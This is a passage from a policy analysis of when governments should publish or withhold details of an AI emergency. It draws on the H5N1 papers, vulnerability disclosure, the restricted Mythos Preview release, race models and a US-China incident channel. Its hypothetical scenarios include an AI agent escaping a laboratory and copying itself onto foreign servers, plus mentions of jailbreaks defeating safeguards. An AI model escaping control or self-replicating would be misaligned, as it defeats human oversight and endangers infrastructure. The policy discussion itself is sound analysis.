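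Public health researchers needed some of the omitted details to watch for dangerous strains. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) promised a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need, but nobody managed to build one. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, experts agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they thought national and international laws were too complex to set up such a system quickly. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that they preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

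On 30 March the board reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, and it supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons:

- The authors had clarified their results, and the altered viruses no longer appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.
- New field evidence, still unpublished, suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials to monitor the virus in nature.
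- Other countries might think that the United States was hoarding health information, and stop cooperating in preparing for a pandemic.

The six dissenters had read the same papers, but they thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit from it soon. The board's members therefore disagreed about the facts as well as how to weigh them.

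Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said redaction could not work because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. In April, Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, accepted the board's advice in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012). The journals published both papers in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

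This reversal only partly supports the case for openness, though supporters often cite it. The board changed its mind partly because the papers seemed less dangerous than it first believed, and it still opposed publishing anything that would let someone build a lethal, airborne virus. The reversal is better evidence of the need to prepare. A government that wants to withhold technical details from the public but share them with defenders needs a list of recipients, a legal basis and an office to run the system, and it is unlikely to create all three during a crisis.

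### Al-Qaeda's 1999 memo

Officials can also point attackers toward a danger by voicing alarm about it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a close associate of Osama bin Laden, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief about biological weapons. He said that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", referring to Western officials' repeated public warnings that the weapons were easy to make. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of 2001.

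René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, think Zawahiri may have had William Cohen, the US defence secretary, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traces al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground. In 1998, bin Laden had also called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The accounts are compatible, since al-Qaeda may already have wanted a weapon of mass destruction when American officials suggested a type. But we cannot tell from one message what the group would have done if Cohen had not displayed the sugar.

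Despite its interest, al-Qaeda failed to build a weapon. It budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme, and the microbiologist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. It abandoned its laboratory near Kandahar in late 2001. A public warning about AI that included dangerous technical detail might be riskier, because a capable model could supply some of the skill that al-Qaeda lacked.

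Zawahiri noticed the repeated claim that the weapons were easy to make. The fourth sentence of the water draft, "Anyone could do the same", is a similar claim, and utilities do not need it to protect themselves.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software engineers often deal with dangerous information, and most follow a procedure called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A person who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers responsible for the software. The maintainer writes a repair, or patch. The finder then publishes the flaw so users know why to install the patch and other engineers can avoid the same mistake.

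Whoever finds a software flaw usually sets a deadline for making it public, because the maintainer could otherwise ignore a private report for years. Deadlines also cause disputes, as in January 2015, when Google published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) is a typical policy. The company normally tells the public about a flaw after 90 days, or when a patch is available if that is sooner. It then waits about 45 more days before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the company aims for a patch or another protective measure within seven days, because they already know about the flaw.

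The flaw in the water software suits this procedure well because one manufacturer can repair it, and the minister has a natural time to publish the details, once the utilities have installed the repair.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an early-warning system in which a government coordinator would handle dangerous abilities in AI models. In its example, a company discovers that its model can break into simulated computer systems. The coordinator tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result and arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before the ability becomes public.

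Withholding the technical detail could work if defenders can finish preparing. But the model itself may have no fault that its developer can fix. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A developer can add safeguards that block dangerous requests, but a jailbreak may defeat them, and removing the ability could make the model worse at defence.

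A developer also can't recall copies of a model's weights. Most users want to install a software company's patch, but a thief who has stolen weights has no reason to replace them with a safer version, and neither does a criminal who downloaded an open model. Anthropic could switch off two models within hours in June because it controlled access to them. If the weights had leaked, officials would have to warn the possible victims at once, because repairing the original model wouldn't stop people from using the copies.

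Some defences take far longer than 90 days to develop. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the closest equivalent to a patch might be a vaccine, and a government that published the method on a fixed date could do so years before the vaccine was ready. The government could still announce the danger while keeping the method secret indefinitely.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

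Anthropic combined publicity with secrecy when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to the model to 11 other founding members, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix their systems before similar models became widely available.

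| | Disclosed in April | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its name, abilities and test results | General access |
| The flaws it found | That there were thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser | Details of the more than 99 per cent that had no patch yet |
| Attack techniques | Examples that used flaws with patches | Those that would work on unpatched software |

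According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling. The company was unusually open about the idea but withheld most of the data. It also created an attention hazard, because criminals learned that AI was worth trying on old, heavily tested software.

Outsiders could not check most of these claims, so Anthropic published *hashes* of some of the reports it was withholding. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. In practice nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, but once the company releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the text has changed. A government could publish a hash of its classified annex on the day it declares an AI emergency. The hash would not prove that the evidence was sound, but once the annex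 was released, officials could not have rewritten it unnoticed to suit events.

The public announcement reached people who had no access to the model. On 17 April, Kertai and Castro (2026) cited it in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, where they asked Congress for $500 million to help organisations use advanced AI to find flaws. By then, outside security researchers had published a joint report on the threat.

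However, secrecy was a problem for defenders outside the project. Partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which limited how widely they could share their findings. Anthropic later relaxed the terms, Tech Brew reports. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because most of them were outside the project.

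Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that verifying, reporting and patching them now took longer than finding them. Anthropic (2026) stated on its public dashboard that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, including some found by its other models, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling the company.

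A fixed deadline is hard to keep at this scale. In June the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still not public. Publishing them on time could have exposed everyone who used the unpatched software to attack, but each delay gives slow maintainers less reason to take the limit seriously.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic is asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The hashes do not resolve his objections, because they show only that a document existed. Independent tests of the model would be better evidence, and testers could publish scores without describing any flaw.

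### When others will soon find the same thing

Secrecy protects very little if attackers are about to make the same discovery. The two H5N1 teams worked separately but found some of the same mutations. Fouchier called this "a shock to me and to Yoshi" in a podcast quoted in CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Because both teams were expert laboratories, the overlap suggests that another expert laboratory could have repeated the work, but not that a terrorist group could have.

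Others also quickly reproduced some of Mythos Preview's results. The security blog flyingpenguin (2026) reports that by June, a researcher named Provos had used two of Anthropic's older models and GLM 5.1, which anyone can download, to reproduce one of the company's showcase discoveries and find new flaws. Another run cost 75 cents and produced eight findings, two of which matched the showcase.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The blog is critical of Anthropic, and a flaw is easier to find again once someone has announced it exists. Finding a flaw is also easier than writing a program to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's previous best model wrote working attacks on known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic compared the abilities involved in the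 jailbreak to those of a public model, GPT-5.5, while disputing the June order.

In the past, secret software flaws often stayed secret for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 of them and estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover about 5.7 per cent within a year. The rate is probably higher now that many people can search the same software with similar AI models.

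Even a short period of secrecy can be useful, depending on how fast the defenders work. In an invented example, 4,000 utilities use the faulty water software. After a private notice, they repair 100 systems a day. After a public warning, they repair 400 a day, because managers treat the job as urgent and the news reaches utilities that the notice missed.

| What the minister does | Repairs per day | Attackers have the method on | Utilities still exposed that day |
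|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 400 | Day 2 | 3,200 |
| Warns the public but withholds the method | 400 | Day 7 | 1,200 |
| Notifies the utilities privately | 100 | Day 20 | 2,000 |

In this case, a public warning that omits the method leaves the fewest utilities exposed. Private notice would leave fewer exposed only if attackers needed more than 28 days to find the flaw themselves. If they needed fewer than eight days, private notice would leave more utilities exposed than publishing everything.

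The table treats attackers as one group, which understates the value of withholding the method. If one skilled gang finds the flaw on day 7, it may keep the discovery to itself, but a published method reaches every criminal at once, including those who could never have found it. Rival governments have the staff and computing power to use a much smaller hint.

Officials can estimate how long attackers will need to find the flaw. They can base the estimate on how long it took the researchers who looked for it without seeing the draft warning. If those researchers found it in an afternoon with a public model, the minister should not count on having 28 days.

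## Anticipating how rival states and laboratories will respond

Analysts in a rival capital will also watch the minister's broadcast about the water software. They will learn that a foreign laboratory has a model that can take over control systems without human help, and that the government there was worried enough to say so. If their country's laboratories are a few months behind, they may advise their leaders to catch up quickly, even if that means less testing. Competing companies could make the same choice. Supporters of secrecy fear that announcing an emergency would start a race, because competitors would know that a breakthrough is possible and near.

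Supporters of openness reply that rivals usually notice when something important is happening, and may imagine something worse than the truth if nobody explains it.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to study such a race. Several teams, which could be states or companies, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team:

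- has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners.
- chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- gets a score of c − s. The team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and nothing after a disaster, where e is *enmity*. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

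Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake by choosing one just below s − Δ, and it then averages almost s − Δ points. If it lets the leader win, it averages s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to cut its safety level to Δ/e to keep the laggard from trying. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent. If the lead is 0.9, the probability falls to 10 per cent.

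The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams do not know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to this position in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Announcing that a model had reached some dangerous ability would remove part of that ignorance. But developers now know much more about what their methods can achieve, so they would learn less from an announcement than they would have in 2013.

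Learning a rival's capability as well as one's own raises the risk in the second and fourth rows, lowers it in the third and makes no difference in the first. If teams know just their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones don't, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even one between strong teams.

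The number of teams also affects the risk. In the second row, if five teams know one another's capabilities, the risk rises from 42 to 67 per cent. A government can't reduce the number of rival states, but it may be able to order every laboratory on its own territory to stop. That would end the domestic race, whatever the laboratories had learned from the announcement, but not the foreign one.

The model leaves out news about danger, which would be an important part of a real emergency announcement. Its teams already know exactly how their precautions affect the risk, so they can only receive news about capability. In reality, a laboratory that hears that a competitor lost control of an AI system might add precautions to its own, particularly if the two systems are similar. The teams in the model also can't negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy could make it harder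 to build the trust that an agreement would need.

### When openness makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object to the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model of two states a better score only improves the odds. The first state wins with probability

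exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If the first state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20.

States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is less risky when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. In that case, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of reduced competition in uneven ones.

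A small lead in resources probably matters a lot when a new technology extends an existing one, and little when researchers still have to search through many ideas to find one that works. AI has features of both cases. Developers have made much of their progress by scaling up familiar designs, which suggests that a small lead could be decisive. But nobody knows which discoveries are still missing, or whether the first state to build a much more powerful system could keep its advantage.

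The rival's hostility also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study from the research organisation GovAI, finds that a moderately adversarial laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that a wide gap between competitors lowers the risk when their rivalry is mild but raises it when the rivalry is bitter. An announcement that reveals a large lead might therefore calm a friendly competitor but provoke a hostile one.

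Nobody has tested these models against a real AI race. Officials can use them to decide what to ask their intelligence agencies, such as how close the rival is and whether it already knows, but not to calculate the risk of an announcement.

### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 Flyorov, then serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

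Flyorov was right. American scientists had been withholding papers on fission since 1940 to keep them from Germany. But Stalin had better evidence than Flyorov's letter, because Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained detailed reports on the bomb. Historians disagree about how much the letter influenced the decision to resume research that autumn.

The silence also protected some valuable information. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled partly by their own measurements, relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy therefore helped to hide the American project's method, though not its existence. The same distinction between existence and method applies to the wording of a public warning.

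Uncertainty about Germany helped start the American atomic bomb programme. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support research on uranium, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues use his remark to show that a state may race because it does not know how far behind its rival is. Germany had no reason to reveal its slow progress, so the Americans had to assume the worst.

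A secret AI project would leave signs that a rival could notice. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. A rival could also watch for cancelled conference talks, or for a large data centre that never produces a product. Before choosing secrecy, officials should ask someone outside the project to list what a foreign analyst could already see.

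### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It had announced its plans two years earlier. The launch did not greatly surprise US intelligence, but it shocked the American public and many members of Congress. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, reported the launch modestly on the first day and gave it banner headlines only after seeing the foreign reaction.

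Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and approved large subsidies for education in science and languages, although President Eisenhower had wanted a more restrained response. Sputnik is therefore good evidence that a public event can push a government into a race even if the government's experts learn little from the event. The same could happen if a minister announced an AI ability that foreign intelligence agencies already knew about, since legislators and voters in those countries might hear of it for the first time.

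Secrecy also made it harder to calm Americans down. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights gave Eisenhower grounds to doubt claims that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, but he would not publish the photographs. A government whose rival has just announced an AI emergency could have the same problem if its best evidence that the rival is not ahead comes from spying.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Sputnik was a success that other countries wanted to match. A government that announces an AI emergency is admitting that something dangerous has happened, and a rival would gain no prestige by losing control of its own model. The comparison would fit much better if a minister announced the water finding as proof of the country's technical lead.

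### The Cuban Missile Crisis

President Kennedy used secrecy at the beginning and end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and publicity in the middle. On 16 October 1962 he learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and his advisers discussed their options privately for six days. Kennedy first leaned towards an air strike, but chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down. If the news had come out on the first day, Kennedy would have been pressed to act before he changed his mind. By 21 October newspapers had much of the story, and he asked them to hold it.

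On the 22nd, Kennedy announced the discovery and the blockade on television and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. After making that demand publicly, he could not easily accept less. But on 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove his missiles. The only concession he received in public was a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba.

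The Jupiters were gone by the following April, but the explicit bargain stayed secret for many years. In the meantime, many Americans believed that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat. Nobody told Vice President Lyndon Johnson about the bargain, and he became president 13 months later. A secret concession can end a crisis but leave a country, and even its next leader, with the wrong idea of how to handle another.

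Kennedy and his advisers could deliberate in private for six days because Soviet leaders did not know what the Americans had found, and because several of the missile sites in Cuba were unfinished. Officials dealing with a contained AI model might have as long, but they would not if the model were already copying itself across foreign networks.

### Secret restraint and public commitments

Rivals sometimes help keep each other's secrets. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments do this to stop a limited conflict from growing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American officials knew but did not publicise it, because angry voters might have demanded a wider war. The secrecy also showed each government that the other was holding back.

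The same reasoning could apply if an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in another. The two governments might contain the incident quietly, without either having to threaten the other in public. But they would need the cooperation of everyone who had seen the evidence. In 1950 pilots and intelligence officers had most of the evidence, but after an AI incident a private company may have the logs and can publish its own account, as Hugging Face did in July.

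The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, a penalty he called *audience costs*. A public threat is therefore easier to believe than a private one, but also harder to abandon. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened another country and backed down than of one who had stayed out altogether. A 2011 study of real crises by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found much less evidence that such costs mattered, partly because leaders avoid making clear threats.

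Which of the two arguments applies depends on whose behaviour officials want to change. To convince a rival that they have halted their own AI project, officials should say so publicly, because employees and legislators could then expose a broken promise. If they want the rival to halt its project, a private request is more likely to work, since the rival's leaders could agree without appearing to give in. A public demand might also commit both sides to a confrontation over evidence that later turns out to be wrong.

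### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that states will sabotage a rival that comes close to building AI far beyond human ability. Other states have a reason to stop the project because the rival could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Fear of sabotage should then deter any state from trying. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe increasingly serious actions, from spying and hidden interference with training to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and threats against other targets.

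If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a government that announced a decisive lead would give its rivals a reason to attack. Concealing the lead would not be safe either. They argue that satellites could easily observe a huge government project in the desert, and that spies could read most companies' internal messages by exploiting one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone. Even rumours that a state was fortifying its data centres could cause alarm. They therefore want states to explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, and to allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. A government that had done this could announce an AI emergency with less risk, because its rivals would already know how to check its claims.

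Hidden sabotage is a problem for the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But an attack does not deter a state that thinks its training failed by chance. If the training actually did fail by chance, the state might blame a rival, especially during an emergency, and retaliate.

A government also could not easily reassure its rivals by destroying the model it had announced. Barnett argues that once other states know a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to them that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models. For officials who already have such a model, his argument is a reason to let foreign inspectors watch how they secure it.

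### The US–China incident channel

A government can also tell a rival privately and announce the emergency later or not at all. On 25 September 2026, at the end of a Washington summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

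On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither government was publicly known to have sent a warning through the channel or to have announced that it was operating.

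Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Afterwards, Bessent promoted a different AI result, an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how this would work or be monitored. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. The two governments are trying to build a channel for warnings while they compete over the same technology.

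VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who disagreed about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach in Australia would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the victim might receive no alert until the damage was done.

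Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only voluntary federal guidance, so if a developer delayed its report, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, American officials could not warn Beijing in time.

Even a well-designed channel can fail if one side refuses to use it. China suspended regular talks on maritime safety with the US military in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The military channels have been more active recently. A working group on crisis communication met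 in Washington in early November 2026, and the maritime talks followed in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

These interruptions are a reason for officials to use the AI channel regularly for minor matters, so that a message in a crisis is not the first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The earlier superpower hotline was clearly meant from the beginning to carry urgent messages faster. During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington, and Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a faster link the following June. The AI channel also has a purpose, but so far it has no published threshold, staff or procedure.

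### Lost control and strategic leads

Whether to warn a rival depends mainly on whether the emergency threatens both countries or gives one an advantage over the other.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself onto servers in several countries. A rival state's hospitals and power stations may be at risk, and its engineers could help find the copies. The rival may also mistake the agent's activity for a deliberate attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, which could cause great powers to escalate. A private warning within hours would address both problems. It should include the network addresses the agent uses and the traces it leaves behind, but it does not need to include the model's design or weights.

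Warning a rival that an AI agent has escaped onto foreign servers would reveal that the laboratory's security had failed. The rival might try to capture a copy of the agent instead of deleting it, and could use the warning to embarrass the government that sent it. Staying silent is usually more dangerous, because the agent is already on those servers and the rival may find it anyway.

Suppose the model is still secure, and a classified test shows that it can break into the rival's military networks. A warning would help the rival, but the government would lose an advantage and might invite sabotage. The race models are most relevant here, particularly if the rival is close behind and hostile. The case for secrecy is also much stronger, if officials have a realistic chance of keeping the secret. If they don't, they could reassure the rival by reporting the flaws to the software's manufacturers,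 whose repairs anyone could see. They would then be giving up part of the advantage before the rival discovered it.

The emergency in the water example could change from one kind to the other overnight. While the model remains in the laboratory, a rival would see it mainly as a possible weapon. If a criminal group steals it, every country that uses the same control software is in danger, including the rival. Officials should therefore draft the private warning while the model is still secure, and decide then to send it if the model is stolen or escapes.

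The sender also has to persuade the rival that the warning is genuine. A state that is behind has good reason to suspect that a warning from whoever is ahead is only meant to slow it down. The sender can reduce this suspicion by including evidence the rival can check on its own networks, and by stopping similar work at home before asking the rival to stop.

In some cases the sender could also offer something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, another GovAI study, analyses a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside authority to enforce it, because either side would lose the benefits by breaking it. If the rewards for leading are high, however, it works only when the gap between leader and laggard falls within a certain range. Discoveries about how to contain or test a model would be the easiest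 to offer, since the leader also benefits if its rival's models are less likely to escape.

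## Choosing what to publish, and when

Before the minister in the water example decides, officials should have noted which powers are available, who has to act, how the public is likely to react, which details would help an attacker and what foreign governments can already see. They may have only a few hours to turn those notes into a decision. Without a written procedure, they may make a single decision about secrecy and never revisit it. The Bank of England had no such procedure for its secret loans of 2008.

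### A procedure for the decision

1. List the powers. For each measure, note which law authorises it and what that law requires the government to publish. If the power depends on a public declaration, officials must either make one or find another power.
2. List the audiences: everyone who has to act, everyone the law entitles to hear, and everyone who will notice anyway. Count them, because the number affects how long a secret will last.
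3. Decide on each of the five parts separately. Publish a part unless someone can name the harm that publication would do and say what would end that harm.
4. Give every withheld part a publication date or trigger, and name the official who must act on it.
5. Write the statement that the government will issue if the secret leaks tonight.
6. Publish on time. If officials want to postpone, they must make a new written decision with new reasons.
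7. Correct mistakes publicly, and review the whole decision afterwards.

In the water example, steps 3 and 4 might produce this plan:

| Part | What the minister publishes today | What the minister withholds, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The finding of an AI emergency | Nothing |
| Legal basis | The section of the emergency law | Nothing |
| Measures | The ban on the model and the order to disconnect | The list of utilities without the repair, until all have installed it |
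| Criteria | The general test for an emergency | The exact passing score, with a review every year |
| Evidence | A short summary of the test | The laboratory's report, until 95 per cent of utilities have the repair; new decision on day 30 if they do not |

The last row combines a trigger with a date because either can fail on its own. A few utilities may never install the repair, so if publication had to wait for all of them, the report might never come out. A fixed date could arrive while half the utilities were still exposed.

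Mengesha and colleagues argue that states should know well before a threshold is crossed who will act, and with what authority and resources. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. Officials could also ask who would tell the public.

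Mengesha and colleagues also warn against planning for only one scenario. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Draft announcements should therefore cover broad types of event, such as a failed public service or a stolen model, and leave the details blank.

### Four forms of disclosure

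| Form | What the public learns at first | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | All five parts | Many people have to act, and the evidence would not help an attacker | The government cannot take anything back |
| Publication with a classified annex | Everything except the evidence or technical detail | Particular organisations can repair the problem | People have to trust a document they cannot read |
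| Delayed disclosure | Little or nothing until a date or trigger | A few organisations can finish the repair quickly | The secret may leak first |
| Indefinite secrecy | Little or nothing, with no date | No defence is in sight | Nobody has to reconsider the decision |

Full publication is easiest when the damage is already visible. Suisun City had little reason to hide that malware had hit its 911 systems.

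When people know that a report has a classified annex, they may guess at what it says. In 2003 the US government published a congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 but withheld 28 pages about possible foreign support for the hijackers. Many people assumed that the pages proved Saudi Arabia's guilt. When Congress released most of the text in 2016, it contained leads and allegations that investigators had not verified when they wrote the report. The secrecy had encouraged suspicion for 13 years. But because people knew the pages existed, relatives of the dead and members of Congress could campaign for their release.

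Delayed disclosure and indefinite secrecy look the same to the public on the first day. But delayed disclosure sets a date by which officials must act if they want to keep the secret, while under indefinite secrecy they can keep it by doing nothing. The withheld framework for reviewing AI models has no announced publication date, so the White House never has to explain why it is still withholding it.

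Some dangers may have no end date, such as a method for making a biological weapon, but officials can still set a review date and renew the secrecy when it arrives. Such dangers do not justify hiding the existence of the determination or the law behind it. The more serious objection to review dates is that renewal can become a habit, as it has with the cyber emergency that President Obama declared in 2015.

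### The securities delay rule

US securities law has a working system of delayed disclosure. The stock market regulator, the SEC (2023), adopted rules that require listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, broadly those that would matter to a reasonable investor. A company has four business days to publish its report after it decides that an incident is material. The attorney general can postpone publication in stages, which the Department of Justice (2023) sets out in its guidelines:

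| Stage | Maximum length | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First delay | 30 days | Disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second delay | 30 days | The risk continues |
| Final delay | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing risk to national security |
| Any further delay | Not fixed | The attorney general says it is necessary, and the SEC agrees to grant an exemption |

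The department considers whether disclosing an incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. A break-in at a power company may threaten thousands of people, while a public report of it adds nothing to the threat. According to the guidelines, disclosure is dangerous less often than the incident itself, and prompt publication often benefits public safety and national security. Officials could easily confuse the two dangers in an AI emergency, because the more frightening a model is, the more natural secrecy feels.

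The guidelines expect requests for delay to fit a few situations:

- The hackers used a technique with no known remedy, and a report could lead to more attacks.
- The affected system holds sensitive government information that a report would expose to further intrusion.
- Engineers are repairing critical infrastructure, and the repair would suffer if the attackers learned that someone had noticed them.
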